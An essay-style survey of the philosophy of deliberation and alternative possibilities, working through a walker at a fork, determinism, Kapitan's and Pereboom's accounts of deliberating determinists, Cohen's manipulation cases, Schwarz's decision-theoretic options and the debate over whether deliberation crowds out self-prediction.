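# What it means for an agent to say it could have acted otherwise

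## What is an agent saying when it says it could have acted otherwise?

Before choosing, people say that they can do this or that, and afterwards they may say that they could have done the other thing. Philosophers have studied this "could" mainly because of the problem of free will. If the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including choices, it is hard to see how the other thing was ever possible. Linguists study "could" alongside "can", "may" and "might", a family of words whose meaning shifts with context. Writing about artificial intelligence, Yudkowsky (2008) discussed the word in *Possibility and Could-ness* because he expected someone to object that a machine makes no choices, since it could not have done anything other than what it did.

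A walker comes to a fork in a path. On a scale of how much she enjoys a walk, she expects the left path to be worth 3 and the right path to be worth 5. She takes the right path and finds it flooded, so the outcome is worth 0. She says, "I could have gone left."

It is not obvious what would make her remark true, though most people would accept it without a thought. She did not go left, and a film of the fork would show her taking only one path. Yudkowsky raises the same difficulty with an example about apples. Anyone can check that there are three apples on a table, but it is unclear what they would look for to check that there could have been four.

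### Deliberation, options and ability

The walker at the fork is deliberating, which means she is reasoning in order to settle which of several incompatible actions to take. Her options are the actions she is choosing among. *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives* (Kapitan 1986), which also uses the example of a man at a fork in a path, points out that a deliberator takes each option to be open and can be wrong. If there is a locked gate around the first bend of the left path, going left is still one of the walker's options, because she is still weighing it, but she lacks the ability to get through. An agent has an ability when an action is within its power, whether or not it acts.

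Philosophers distinguish general abilities from specific ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) compares a trained tennis player at the service line, racquet and ball in hand, with an equally trained player who has no racquet and is miles from a court. Both have the general ability to serve, because they have learned how, but only the player at the line has the specific ability to serve now. The walker is claiming a specific ability: she means that she was able to take the left path at the fork, as things then stood, and not just that she is generally able to walk such paths.

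In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle held that people deliberate only about "things that are in our power and can be done". Nobody, he observed, deliberates about the diagonal of a square, the solstices, drought and rain, or the lucky discovery of treasure. Nor does any Spartan deliberate about the best constitution for the Scythians, a distant people whom Spartans did not govern. According to Aristotle, if the moving principle of an action, the source from which it starts, is in the man himself, then it is in his power to act or not to act, whereas a man carried off by the wind contributes nothing.

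He also says that deliberation requires some doubt, so people deliberate about medicine and navigation but not about how to write the letters of the alphabet. And deliberation concerns only the future. No one chooses to have sacked Troy, because what is past "is not capable of not having taken place". So by the time the walker reaches the flood, she can no longer deliberate about which way to go at the fork. When she says "I could have gone left", she is not describing an option she still has.

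### Three uses of "could"

While she stands at the fork, she can say "I could go left or I could go right" or, equally well, "I can do either". This is the forward-looking use of "could". She is talking about her own power over what happens next.

She can also say "the right path could be flooded", meaning that nothing she knows rules out a flood. "Might" would fit just as well, since the sentence isn't about anyone's power to act. Yudkowsky shows how different this use is from the other with an example about heart attacks. Most adults can truthfully say that they could have one at any time, but someone who said they could have one "any time I wanted to" would be claiming a very unusual ability.

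G. E. Moore, a Cambridge philosopher, suggested that "I could have done something different" sometimes means only that I might have, for all anyone could have known for certain beforehand. Austin (1956), in *Ifs and Cans*, thought this use might be a vulgarism, with "could" said where the speaker should have said "might". But people often use "could" this way, so the same sentence can be true in one sense and false in another.

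Suppose a friend knows that the walker always takes the path she rates higher, and that she has rated the right path 5 and the left path 3. "She could go left" is then false as a statement of the friend's uncertainty, because the friend knows the walker will go right, but true as a statement about the walker's power, because the left path is clear and her legs are sound. The locked gate reverses the two answers. If nobody knows about the gate and the walker has not yet compared the paths, "I could go all the way along the left path" is true as a statement of her uncertainty but false as a claim about her power.

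Yudkowsky gives a sharper example of a man at the edge of a cliff who does not want to die. "I could jump" is true if the man means that he would jump if he chose to. It may also be physically impossible that he will jump, because his brain is built so that he will never choose to. These claims are consistent on this reading of "could", though a critic may doubt that a man who cannot choose to jump has the ability to jump in any sense worth having.

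The backward-looking use, as in the walker's "I could have gone left", is the hardest to pin down because English speakers use "could have" in several ways. *Past possibility cross-linguistically* (Chen, Hohaus and colleagues, 2016) starts from the linguist Cleo Condoravdi's observation that "He might have won the game" can be meant in two ways. Someone who missed the end of the match can say it to mean that, for all she knows, he won, and she cannot then add "but he didn't". Someone who watched him lose can say it to mean that, at an earlier point in the match, it was still possible that he would go on to win, and she can naturally add "but he didn't".

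"Could have" is ambiguous in the same way. A walker with a concussion, trying to work out which way she came, might say "I could have gone left" and mean that perhaps she did. The walker at the flood knows she went right. She could naturally add "but I didn't" to her remark, so she is not expressing uncertainty about where she went.

Austin drew another distinction, which Latin marks with different verb forms. "I could have" sometimes means "I was in a position to" (*potui*) and sometimes "I would have been in a position to" (*potuissem*), which needs a condition to complete it. His example is "I could have ruined you this morning", which is complete if the speaker had the means and held back. If he adds "if I had had one more vote", he is saying that he lacked the means. Similarly, a walker who says "I could have gone left" may be reporting that she had the ability, while one who adds "if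 someone had unlocked the gate" is admitting that she lacked it. When she regrets not going left, she means the first, since it would be strange to dwell on a path that was closed to her.

Words like "might have" can also report a speaker's past uncertainty. Chen and colleagues discuss a woman named Sophie who looks in the freezer for ice cream and finds none. Asked why she looked, she answers, "There might have been ice cream in the freezer." She now knows there was none, but she is reporting what was possible as far as she knew *then*. Many linguists had denied that such words can be used this way, but Chen and colleagues compared 12 languages from seven families and found these readings in several, including Dutch and German. The walker can use the same form about the flood: "The right path might have been dry, for all I knew." She might even mean "I could have gone left" in this way,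 reporting only that, at the fork, she did not yet know which way she would go.

That leaves two things she could be claiming when she expresses regret: that she had the power to go left, and that nothing she knew had yet ruled it out. In daily life nobody needs to choose between these claims, since usually both are true.

### What the speaker holds fixed

The linguist Angelika Kratzer argued in the 1970s that words like "could" have one meaning with a gap in it, which the speaker fills, aloud or silently, with a phrase beginning "in view of". John can lift 200 pounds in view of his physical abilities, and he might be the murderer in view of the evidence. Hacquard (2011), in *Modality*, sets out Kratzer's reasons for rejecting the view that "could" is simply ambiguous, like "bank". The same range of meanings appears in too many languages to be a coincidence, and each meaning splits into finer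 ones. A child who "may watch television" may do so under his father's rules or his mother's, and treating every such difference as an ambiguity would require a separate word "may" for each parent.

It is then consistent to say that the walker could go left, given her legs and the state of the path, and that she could not, given what her friend knows about her habits. People can also vary how much they hold fixed. In *Forking Paths*, Kimpton-Nye asks whether you could run a three-minute mile. Given human biology as it is, you apparently couldn't, but human evolution could have taken a different course, and if we let that vary, the answer changes.

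An agent's actions are metaphysically open if more than one is still possible given the laws of nature and the entire past up to the moment of choice, including the agent's own thoughts. Epistemic openness requires much less. A choice is epistemically open when the agent cannot tell from what it takes as settled which action it will take. Kapitan's hiker means this when he says that "as far as I can tell" it is up to him which path he takes. He has only noticed that he has not made up his mind, and has not established that the past and the laws of nature leave more than one path possible.

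### Determinism

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix a single future. Kadri Vihvelin's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) gives a standard, more exact definition, on which a complete description of the world at any one time, together with a complete statement of the laws, entails a complete description of the world at every other time. Whether our world is deterministic is an open question. Some people think quantum physics has refuted determinism, and others dispute this.

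Determinism is easy to confuse with three other ideas. The first is predictability. The laws might fix the walker's choice even if no finite being could ever know enough to predict it. The second is that there are already truths about the future. Fatalists argue that if it was true yesterday that the walker would go right, then she had to go right. Philosophers generally reject this argument because something can be true without being necessary. She may have been able to go left even though it was true that she would not. The third is that her choice makes no difference. In a deterministic world, her comparison of 5 with 3 can still cause her to go right, and she would have gone left if she had rated the paths the other way round.

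That last remark is a counterfactual, a statement about what would be true if the facts were different. Regret involves many counterfactuals, and the painful one here is "If I had gone left, I would have had 3 instead of 0". This is a different claim from "I could have gone left", and one can be true when the other is false. If the walker had flown over the flood, she would have kept her feet dry, but she has no reason to reproach herself for not doing so, because she cannot fly.

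Determinism does exclude metaphysical openness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) describes the usual picture of an open future as a garden of forking paths that branch off from a single past. In a deterministic world, the garden has only one path. Incompatibilists conclude that an agent in such a world would lack free will, usually because they think it could never do otherwise than it does. Compatibilists hold that free will and determinism can both be true. Some say that the ability to do otherwise survives determinism, and others say that free will never required it.

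A person can accept either label without having an opinion on whether determinism is true. Many recent writers define both positions by whether determinism would rule out moral responsibility, which is a separate question from whether it would rule out the ability to act otherwise. Someone could decide that the walker was able to go left and still not know whether anybody ever deserves blame.

### The puzzle

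Put together, these pieces do not fit comfortably:

1. An agent that deliberates seems to need more than one action open to it.
2. If determinism is true, the whole past and the laws leave open only one.
3. Deliberation works anyway, because an agent that compares its options will tend to choose better than one that does not.
4. An agent that regrets its choice speaks as if the other actions had been there to take.

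The easiest answer is that a deliberator needs only epistemic openness. The walker has to be undecided at the fork, and determinism allows that. Yudkowsky takes roughly this view, arguing that a procedure that picks the best action has to work out what would follow from several, even if it was always going to pick the same one. But this answer seems inadequate when she gets to the flood. If she can truthfully say only that she had not yet known which way she would go, it is hard to see why that should upset her. She seems to want the stronger claim that she was able to take the left path, so it matters a great deal whether ability requires metaphysical openness.

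In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant argues that a being which "cannot act otherwise than under the idea of freedom" is therefore free in a practical respect. All the laws bound up with freedom, above all the moral law, hold for such a being just as they would if its will had been proved free in theoretical philosophy. Kant's ground for this is that reason cannot consciously regard itself as directed from elsewhere. A walker who thought of her decision purely as something about to happen to her would be waiting for it rather than deciding.

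Kant says in a footnote that he takes this route to avoid having to prove freedom in theory as well, and that his argument holds even if that question stays unsettled. This may be enough for the walker at the fork, who only has to choose. But it does not establish whether she is right when she is standing in water an hour later and says she could have gone left.

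## What must a deliberating agent believe about its alternatives?

Kant thought that a rational being cannot act except under the idea of freedom. In the twentieth century, several philosophers turned this into a claim about what a deliberator must believe. They held that the walker at the fork cannot deliberate about the two paths unless she believes she is able to take either one, and they understood this ability as one that determinism would rule out. If they are right, a walker who believes in determinism has inconsistent beliefs whenever she deliberates.

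Richard Taylor started from the idea that a choice is up to the person who makes it. He argued that if a walker thinks events outside her control have already settled which path she will choose, she cannot also think that the choice is up to her. Carl Ginet argued that a deliberator must believe that her choice is effective, and that no choice would be effective if determinism were true. Peter van Inwagen concluded in 1983 that anyone who rejects free will holds a theory that "he contradicts with every deliberate word and act".

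Van Inwagen supports the view with the example of a man in a room with two doors. The man believes that one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but he has no idea which is which. He can deliberate about which handle to try first, but it seems he cannot deliberate about which door to leave by. Cohen (2018), in *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation*, pairs this with Taylor's example of a soldier who knows that his superiors have posted an order about carrying arms today and that he will have to obey it, but does not know what the order is. The soldier can guess whether he will be armed, but he has nothing to decide.

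Taylor and van Inwagen explain both examples by saying that neither man believes he is able to do each of the things he is considering. A determinist who thinks only one of her options is ever possible, but doesn't know which, seems to be in the same position as the man with the two doors.

### Kapitan's account

Kapitan gives an account on which a determinist can deliberate without contradicting herself. He begins with his undecided hiker at the fork. A companion asks the hiker whether he can take either path, and the hiker says he certainly can, depending on which he chooses. The hiker also says he is not aware of anything that will cause him to choose one path over the other.

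Kapitan draws what he calls the presumption of efficacy from the hiker's first answer. To treat an action as open, an agent must presume that she would perform it if and only if she chose to. Presuming something, in this sense, can mean taking it for granted without ever putting it into words. The hiker has probably never consciously thought that her legs will carry her left if she chooses left, but she relies on it.

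Efficacy alone is not enough, as Kapitan shows with the example of Nadia in an ice cream shop. She believes that she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose to. But she dislikes the taste and knows that it would give her a horrible rash, and she has concluded that these facts will cause her not to choose it. She is therefore no longer deciding whether to have chocolate.

What Nadia lacks is a sense that the matter is unsettled. Kapitan calls an action contingent relative to a set of beliefs when those beliefs have neither the consequence that the agent will do it nor the consequence that she will not. His full account combines this with efficacy. An agent presumes that an action is open to her if and only if

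1. she presumes that she would perform it if and only if she chose to, and
2. she presumes that it is contingent relative to any set of her own beliefs.

Several actions form a range of open alternatives for a deliberating agent if she presumes that each of them is open and that she cannot do all of them. Some of them may be compatible. For example, someone deciding whether to go to the butcher's, go to the baker's or stay at home could go to both shops.

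The second clause is about what the agent presumes she believes, which may differ from what she does believe. Kapitan supports this with the example of Mr Hawkins, who decides at 10 a.m. to take his son bowling at 3 p.m. By 2 p.m. he has forgotten the plan and is deliberating about whether to play golf at 3. He has not given up his earlier decision, since he would accept a reminder at once. His beliefs taken together therefore rule out golf, but he can still deliberate about it because he does not realise that anything he believes has settled the matter.

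Kapitan can also explain why the hiker feels uncertain about what he will do. The hiker presumes that going left is contingent relative to any set of his own beliefs. But going left is not contingent relative to a set containing only the belief "I will go left", because it follows from that belief. So if the hiker is minimally rational, he must presume that he does not yet believe "I will go left". It follows that an omniscient being could not deliberate, since it would already know what it was going to do.

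Nothing here requires the hiker to believe that his choice is undetermined. Kapitan thinks that people have confused this requirement with a weaker one. It is plausible that someone deliberating about the left path must not believe that anything has already determined her to take it. But she can lack that belief without believing that nothing has determined her to take it. A determinist believes that something has already fixed which path she will take, but she need not believe that it is the left path or that it is the right.

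Taylor and van Inwagen hold that a deliberating agent must regard each of her options as undetermined. Kapitan agrees that if they were right, a determinist who deliberated would be inconsistent, but he disputes their claim. He tests it with the case of Nadia, who is choosing an ice cream flavour and has 32 left after ruling out chocolate. An astrologer convinces her that the stars have already determined that she will not choose one of the flavours, but does not say which. On Taylor's view, she can no longer deliberate and will have to go without ice cream. Kapitan finds this unreasonable because she is hungry, will get whichever flavour she chooses, and will choose well only if she thinks about it.

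Kapitan admits that intuitions clash here and that it might take experimental psychology to settle the matter. He also notes that some determinists deliberate and deny believing that their choices are undetermined, which he counts as some evidence for his view. Caruso (2020), in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, offers himself as an example. He reports that he deliberated about what to wear one morning while believing that causes beyond his control determine everything he does, and he is more certain of this than of any philosophical argument against it. But his opponents can accept that he deliberated and say that his beliefs were inconsistent at the time. People do hold inconsistent beliefs, so his example does not settle whether these ones conflict.

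*Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* uses the term "ignorance accounts" for accounts of this kind, which trace the appearance of freedom to what the agent does not know. Both sides of the debate over whether people are free can use them. If people are not free, their ignorance may explain why they seem free to themselves, and if they are free, it may be part of their freedom.

### Pereboom's two conditions

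Derk Pereboom, who doubts that people have the free will needed for moral responsibility, gave the most developed version of this approach in *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* (2014), and Caruso adopts that version. Pereboom sets two conditions on rational deliberation, which requires, among other things, that the agent have no inconsistent beliefs that bear on the decision.

Epistemic openness requires that, for each option, the agent is neither certain that she will take it nor certain that she will not. Her taking it must also be consistent with everything that is settled for her at the time, or she must at least not believe that it is inconsistent. A proposition is settled for someone when she believes it and sets aside any doubts about it, for instance in order to deliberate.

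For each option, a deliberating agent must believe that if her deliberation led her to judge it best, then under normal conditions she would take it on the basis of that deliberation. This requirement is called deliberative efficacy.

The openness condition allows for people who have not worked out everything that follows from what they believe. Suppose the walker regards it as settled that the left path crosses the river and that the bridge is down. It follows that she will not get to the end of the left path, but until she puts the two facts together, she can rationally deliberate about walking it. The efficacy condition is stronger than Kapitan's because it connects her action to her judgement about what is best, whereas his connected it only to her choice. Chevarie-Cossette (2020), in *Sceptical Deliberations*, suggests going back to choice, because people often have to choose between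 options when they judge neither to be better.

The man in the room with two doors meets the openness condition, because he can't tell from what he knows which door he will leave by. But he fails the efficacy condition, which requires him to believe of each door that he would leave by it if he judged that best. He knows that this is false of one of them, because one door is locked and will stay locked whatever he judges.

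A walker who believes in determinism is in a different position. She may think that only one of the two paths is possible for her, given the past and the laws of nature, but nothing is blocking the other one. If she does not take it, that will be because she did not judge it best, and she can still believe that she would have taken it if she had. The man, by contrast, cannot go through the locked door whatever he decides. The same difference explains why Nadia can go on choosing after her visit to the astrologer. One flavour is ruled out because she will not choose it, even though the shop would sell it to her.

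So Taylor and van Inwagen were probably right that the man cannot rationally deliberate about which door to leave by. But his case does not show that a determinist cannot deliberate, because the efficacy condition explains his difficulty without reference to determinism.

### Betty and the neuroscientists

This reply works only if the man's situation really differs from the determinist's. Widerker (2019), in *Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism*, calls Pereboom's defence the most sophisticated available but argues that it fails here, because Pereboom cannot explain the relevant difference between a case where it would be irrational to deliberate and a case that he regards as suitable for deliberation. One way to support such a charge would be to find someone who meets both of Pereboom's conditions and still cannot rationally deliberate.

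Cohen thinks he has found one. Betty has two buttons. If she presses the left one, she will receive $1,000, which would help with her debts, and if she presses the right one, the money will go to the charity Oxfam. She believes that a team of neuroscientists has tossed a coin and, depending on how it landed, will briefly make her either more or less selfish while she deliberates. If they make her more selfish, she will decide to press the left button, and if they make her less selfish, she will decide to press the right one, and in either case she will press the button she decides on. She does not know which they will do. They will not interfere with her judgement about which button she has most reason to press.

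Betty meets the openness condition, since her beliefs leave open which button she will press. Cohen argues that she also meets the efficacy condition, because that condition includes the phrase "under normal conditions". Pereboom needs the phrase because people can deliberate rationally while suspecting that they will be weak-willed. A millionaire, for example, can deliberate about how much to give to charity while thinking she may well give less than she ought to. Betty can likewise believe that under normal conditions she would press whichever button she judged best, but that conditions today are not normal.

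Cohen uses a principle about causal influence to argue that Betty still cannot rationally deliberate. Suppose someone believes that another person will either cause an event or prevent it, and that she has no influence over which. Then, Cohen says, she cannot rationally deliberate about whether to let the event happen. For example, if Alex is watching a live billiards match on television, and the next shot will pocket one of two balls depending on how the player strikes the cue ball, Alex cannot rationally deliberate about which ball to let drop. Betty has no more influence over the neuroscientists than Alex has over the player, so on this principle she cannot rationally deliberate about which button to press.

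Cohen then changes the story in stages. In one version the neuroscientists programmed Betty at the start of her life, and in another the training practices of her community shaped how she reasons. In the last version she is an ordinary person who believes that the past and the laws of nature determine everything. He sees no relevant difference between any version and the next, so if Betty cannot rationally deliberate in the first, she cannot in the last.

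Caruso argues in the opposite direction. He starts from the ordinary person, who he thinks can deliberate, and concludes that Betty can deliberate in all four versions. He thinks Cohen's principle goes wrong because of an important difference between Alex and Betty. Nothing Alex thinks or decides affects the billiards match, whereas the neuroscientists can get Betty to press a button only through her own desires and decision. Caruso proposes that the only control rational deliberation requires is that the causes of the action run through the agent's own capacities as an agent and that the action result from her decision.

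Cohen anticipated this reply. He grants that an exception for the deliberator's own decisions would save his opponents' position, but he calls it ad hoc, though he does not expect them to agree. Caruso does not think it is ad hoc, and he has a good case, because whether an event depends on someone's own decision seems like it should matter to whether she can deliberate about it.

But Caruso's reply doesn't remove an odd feature of Betty's case. In all four combinations of her judgement and the neuroscientists' influence that Cohen sets out, the button she presses depends only on the influence. If they make her more selfish, she presses left, even if she has judged that she ought to press right. Like the man with the two doors, she therefore expects her judgement about what is best to make no difference, whereas the ordinary determinist expects her own judgement to make a difference nearly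 every time. A defender of Pereboom could therefore agree with Cohen that Betty cannot rationally deliberate about which button to press, but deny that the same is true of the walker.

Cohen would probably answer that in a deterministic world, too, a small change in how selfish we are can guarantee that we act against our judgement. That is true, but believing in determinism gives nobody a reason to expect this on any particular occasion. The defender would still have to tighten Pereboom's condition, perhaps by requiring the agent to believe that conditions may well be normal this time, which the millionaire believes and Betty does not.

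The dispute stems from a disagreement about control. Cohen believes that rational deliberation and moral responsibility involve the same kind of control, so stories about manipulators threaten both or neither. Caruso thinks such stories show that people under determinism are not morally responsible in the sense of deserving blame or praise, but that deliberation needs much less control than this kind of responsibility does.

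Even if a determinist's beliefs are consistent, she might find them hard to live with. Levy (2006), in *Determinist deliberations*, argues that defenders of deliberating determinists must also show that people can accept determinism and deliberate without great psychological strain, and that earlier examples had not shown this. He offers his own example, which is meant to show that someone can do both without inconsistency or strain.

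### Does a deliberator need to believe that she is able to act?

Van Inwagen wrote that all philosophers who had thought about deliberation agreed that nobody can deliberate about whether to do something without believing that it is possible for her to do it. This claim sounds weak enough for everyone to accept, because it leaves open what kind of possibility is involved, but Neil Levy argues in *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis* that it is false.

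Everyday cases support him. Chevarie-Cossette describes James, who is deciding whether to walk to work by Oxford Street or Divinity Street. James has no settled belief that either street is open, but he has no reason to think that either is blocked, so he assumes for the purpose of deciding that he can get through. People also make long-term plans on assumptions like this. Someone deciding whether to have children may take it for granted that she will be alive in twenty years, without any belief about the year she will die.

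The philosopher Karen Nielsen gives a more extreme case, based on the climber Aron Ralston, whose hand was trapped under a boulder. After days of waiting for help, a climber in this position may realise that he will survive only if he cuts off his hand with a pocket knife. He may well doubt that he has the courage to do it, but it would be irrational of him not to consider it, since he will die otherwise.

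Chevarie-Cossette takes such examples to show that a deliberator need not believe that her options are available. He thinks she must still not believe that they are unavailable, or even that one of her two options is unavailable when she doesn't know which. The same examples are a problem for Pereboom's efficacy condition as it stands, since James lacks the belief that his choice of street will succeed. Chevarie-Cossette would weaken that condition in the same way, to require only that the deliberator not believe that her decision would fail.

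Chevarie-Cossette also thinks that philosophers should ask about someone who believes outright that she never has more than one thing she can do, rather than about a determinist. A determinist may believe that she can do otherwise, because she may be a compatibilist. Even if compatibilism is false, it can be rational to believe it, just as a physician in antiquity could deliberate rationally about bloodletting while falsely believing that it helped. Cohen avoids this complication by assuming that determinism rules out the ability to do otherwise and that a rational deliberator makes no mistake about this.

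Chevarie-Cossette gives the example of Skye, who is deciding whether to run or swim. She believes she cannot do one of these, but does not know which. He argues that she cannot rationally decide on either. It makes no sense to announce "I shall swim this afternoon, though I cannot", because decisions are for making plans and nobody can plan on doing what she thinks is impossible. It is hardly better to say "Either I can't run or I can't swim, I don't know which, but I shall run."

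Skye could reply that once she has decided to run, she can predict that she will run and infer that she can. Chevarie-Cossette accepts that this makes her more rational than the man with the two doors. But between deciding and drawing this inference, she has decided on something that, for all she believes, she may well be unable to do. Sometimes the gap will last much longer. Suppose she decides to visit her mother in a fortnight but suspects she will not get round to it. Since Skye thinks she can do only what she will in fact do, she must also suspect that she is unable to visit. Someone who believes she has alternatives can doubt that she will visit without doubting that she can.

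Skye's best reply is that in one sense of "can" she can do either, since she would run if she decided to run and would swim if she decided to swim. Chevarie-Cossette says that she then has alternatives after all, and that it would be ad hoc to use one sense of "can" when deliberating and another when denying that she is free. But using two senses is not obviously ad hoc. If Kratzer is right, "can" always depends on what the speaker is holding fixed, and people hold different things fixed for different purposes. When Skye is deliberating, it would be strange for her to hold fixed the decision she is trying to make. When she is wondering whether the past left her any choice, she holds fixed the whole past and everything that follows from it. She does not need to settle whether the first sense of "can" is enough for freedom in order to decide what to do.

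### When the agent is wrong about its options

If a gate were locked without the walker knowing, she would be wrong about one of her options. Van Inwagen (2009), in *Metaphysics*, similarly imagines a man called John who is deliberating about whether to leave a room and does not know that someone has locked him in.

Mistakes like John's cause a problem for decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice. In the theory's standard form, a rational agent takes the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the agent thinks they are. To apply the theory, we need to know which options the agent has. *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) describes an agent who believes she can do A or B when in fact she can do A or C. Suppose B and C both have a higher expected utility than A. It seems wrong for the theory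 to recommend either B, which she cannot do, or C, which she does not know she can do.

The walker could easily be in this position. Suppose she knows the left path leads to a wood, and she expects a walk there to be worth 3. She believes the right path leads to a lake, and that a walk there would be worth 5. In fact it leads to a waterfall she has never heard of, and a walk there would be worth 6. She believes she can walk to the wood or the lake, but she can actually walk to the wood or the waterfall.

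Schwarz first explains that an agent "can" do whatever an available decision would bring about. A decision is available, roughly, if she would make it given some possible variation in her beliefs and desires. A hiker's choice of path at a junction depends on her beliefs and desires and on how she puts them together, whereas someone who falls out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever she thinks or wants. This sense of "can" is compatible with determinism.

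Next he asks how to describe the agent's options, since the description can change what the agent should do according to the theory. Suppose you find a bush of what look like blueberries, but you think there is a 20% chance that they are poisonous tutsan berries. Eating a blueberry is worth 5, eating a tutsan berry −40 and eating nothing 0. If we describe your option as "eat a berry from this bush", its expected utility is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−40) = −4, so you should not eat. If we describe it as "eat a blueberry", the calculation leaves out the risk of poison and the expected utility is 5, so according to the theory you should eat. Even if the berries are blueberries, this is bad advice for someone who does not know that they are.

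A description of an option should not include anything the agent is unsure about. "Walk to the lake" breaks this rule unless the walker is certain where the right-hand path goes. "Take the right-hand path" is better, but she might also be unsure that the path is clear, or even that her legs will work. If we weaken the description to allow for every doubt, we risk losing the differences between her options. Schwarz borrows an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, of a marksman who can hold his rifle in thousands of slightly different ways. Each is a different thing he can do, but he could not describe most of them, let alone be certain that he can do them.

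Schwarz thinks it is nearly right to say that an agent's options are her decisions. A locked gate can stop a walker from going left, but it cannot stop her from deciding to. However, a marksman who holds his rifle at a particular angle makes no decision that he could put into words as "hold the rifle at exactly this angle". People can also be unsure what they have decided, or whether they have the willpower to make a particular decision.

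Schwarz's own answer draws on how engineers build robots. A robot's decision-making part selects a command and sends it to the motors. Its internal model has a label for each command and probabilities for what will happen if the robot sends that command. For one command, the robot might give a probability of 0.8 to moving left and 0.2 to staying where it is, because the floor might be slippery or a glass wall might be in the way. If it learns that the floor has become more slippery, the probabilities might change to 0.5 and 0.5, but the label stays the same. The label stands only for the command and doesn't describe moving left or anything else about the world. The robot learns from experience what tends to follow each command.

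Schwarz proposes to model all rational agents like this. Each decision available to an agent is an inner state that controls what she does next, and in the model each such state has its own label. The labels are her options. Once she has chosen one she is certain of it, but this does not make her certain of any fact about the world outside the model. (Whether she should also assign a probability to a label *before* she chooses is a separate dispute.)

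On this view, the walker is choosing between an option she expects to take her to the wood and one she expects to take her to the lake, not between the destinations themselves. The second option has the higher expected utility, so she should choose it, and she is able to, although it will actually take her to a waterfall. The theory therefore doesn't recommend walking to the lake, which was impossible, or walking to the waterfall, which she could not have planned.

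John's case works the same way. Deciding to leave is one of his options, and it may be rational for him to choose it, although he will only rattle the door handle. If the wall also had a loose panel that he didn't know about, deciding to push on that part of the wall would be an option too, but he would have no reason to choose it because he would expect only a solid wall. Schwarz adds that describing options in the usual way, as "leave the room" or "eat a berry", rarely does any harm for ordinary purposes.

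His account works less well when something interferes with the decision itself. Suppose a demon is watching your brain at a junction and will strike you down as soon as it detects that you are about to decide to turn left. You then cannot decide to turn left, though you may know nothing about the demon and have excellent reasons for turning left. Schwarz is inclined to set such cases aside and apply decision theory only where agents have full control over their decisions. He admits that it is more worrying when an agent merely suspects that there is a demon. The suspicion looks like a good reason not to decide to turn left. But if the demon exists, it will strike you down before you can make that decision. So on the supposition that you make it, there is no demon, and the calculation gives your being struck down a probability of zero.

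## Can an agent predict its own choice, and what does deciding close?

Pereboom's openness condition requires only that a deliberating agent not be certain which option she will take, so the walker at the fork can deliberate while thinking she will probably go right. Some decision theorists find this too permissive, because they think an agent who is still choosing should have no opinion about how likely she is to take each option. The philosopher Isaac Levi summed up their view in the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

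Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the thesis. The weak thesis is that an agent who is choosing gives none of her options a probability of 0 or 1. The strong thesis is that she doesn't give them probabilities at all. Probability here means degree of confidence, so if the walker is nearly sure it will rain, her probability for rain is close to 1. Both theses apply only to the choice she is making now. Levi allows her to estimate how likely she is to go right next Tuesday, or how likely a stranger is to go right today.

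The dispute matters because some well-known theories conflict with one thesis or the other. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory assigns a probability to every proposition, including those about what the agent will do. Game theorists often assume that each player knows that all players, including herself, are rational. If she can also work out which action is rational, she already knows what she will do, and on the weak thesis she has nothing left to choose. Rabinowicz thinks both fields could mostly do without these assumptions, while Levi thinks giving them up would change a great deal.

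### Bets on one's own actions

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, gave two arguments against assigning probabilities to an agent's own actions. One is that the agent doesn't need them to choose well. The walker needs to know how much she would enjoy each path and how likely each is to be flooded, but not how likely she is to take it. Spohn grants that he might say he is very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter. But he takes this as a prediction about his circumstances: the weather will probably be cold, and nobody is likely to offer him 1,000 marks to do it. Once he has to decide whether to wear them, the remark is out of place.

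His other argument is about betting. Decision theorists often measure people's probabilities by the bets they would accept. Suppose a bet pays 200 if it rains, and the walker would be equally willing to buy or sell it for 90. Her betting rate for rain is then 90/200, or 0.45, and the theorist takes this as her probability. Only the ratio matters, so she should also consider 9 a fair price for a bet that pays 20.

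Bets on her own actions work differently because she can win them by acting. She expects the left path to be worth 3 and the right path to be worth 5. Suppose someone offers her bets on her going left, with prices and payments in the same units:

| Price of the bet | Payment if she goes left | Price ÷ payment | Total if she bets and goes left | Better than 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 0.67 | 3 + 9 − 6 = 6 | yes |
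| 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 | no |
| 97 | 100 | 0.97 | 3 + 100 − 97 = 6 | yes |

The first two bets have the same ratio, but she should accept one and refuse the other. She should also accept the third, although nobody would pay 97 for a similar bet on rain without being at least 97% sure of rain. Her decision should depend on whether her profit on the bet is more than 2, the difference in value between the paths. She therefore has no single betting rate for going left and, if probabilities are betting rates, no probability for it either.

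Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, uses a bet on the better option, which here pays 10 if the walker goes right. If she buys the bet for 9 and goes right, she ends up with 5 + 10 − 9 = 6, more than the 5 she would get from the path alone. At 9.90 she still comes out ahead, and at 10 she breaks even. Her fair price is therefore 10, which makes her betting rate 1. If her betting rate is also her probability of going right, she is certain that she will go right.

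Levi combines this result with his own form of the weak thesis, on which every option must remain a serious possibility for the agent. If the walker is certain that she will go right, going left is no longer one of her options. The same would happen in every choice, so only the best options would ever be available, and a rule to choose the best option would never exclude anything. Levi calls this "death to any non trivial account of rational choice", and he avoids it by denying that the walker should assign the probabilities. He allows that she could have them without contradiction, but she could not use them to calculate expected values, and he thinks this would make them useless for deliberation.

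### What the betting arguments leave standing

Rabinowicz replies that Spohn's argument needs the walker to trust herself more than the weak thesis allows. She wins the bet on going left only if she then goes left, so to be sure of winning, she must be sure that she will do whatever is best. If she can also work out what is best, she is certain which path she will take.

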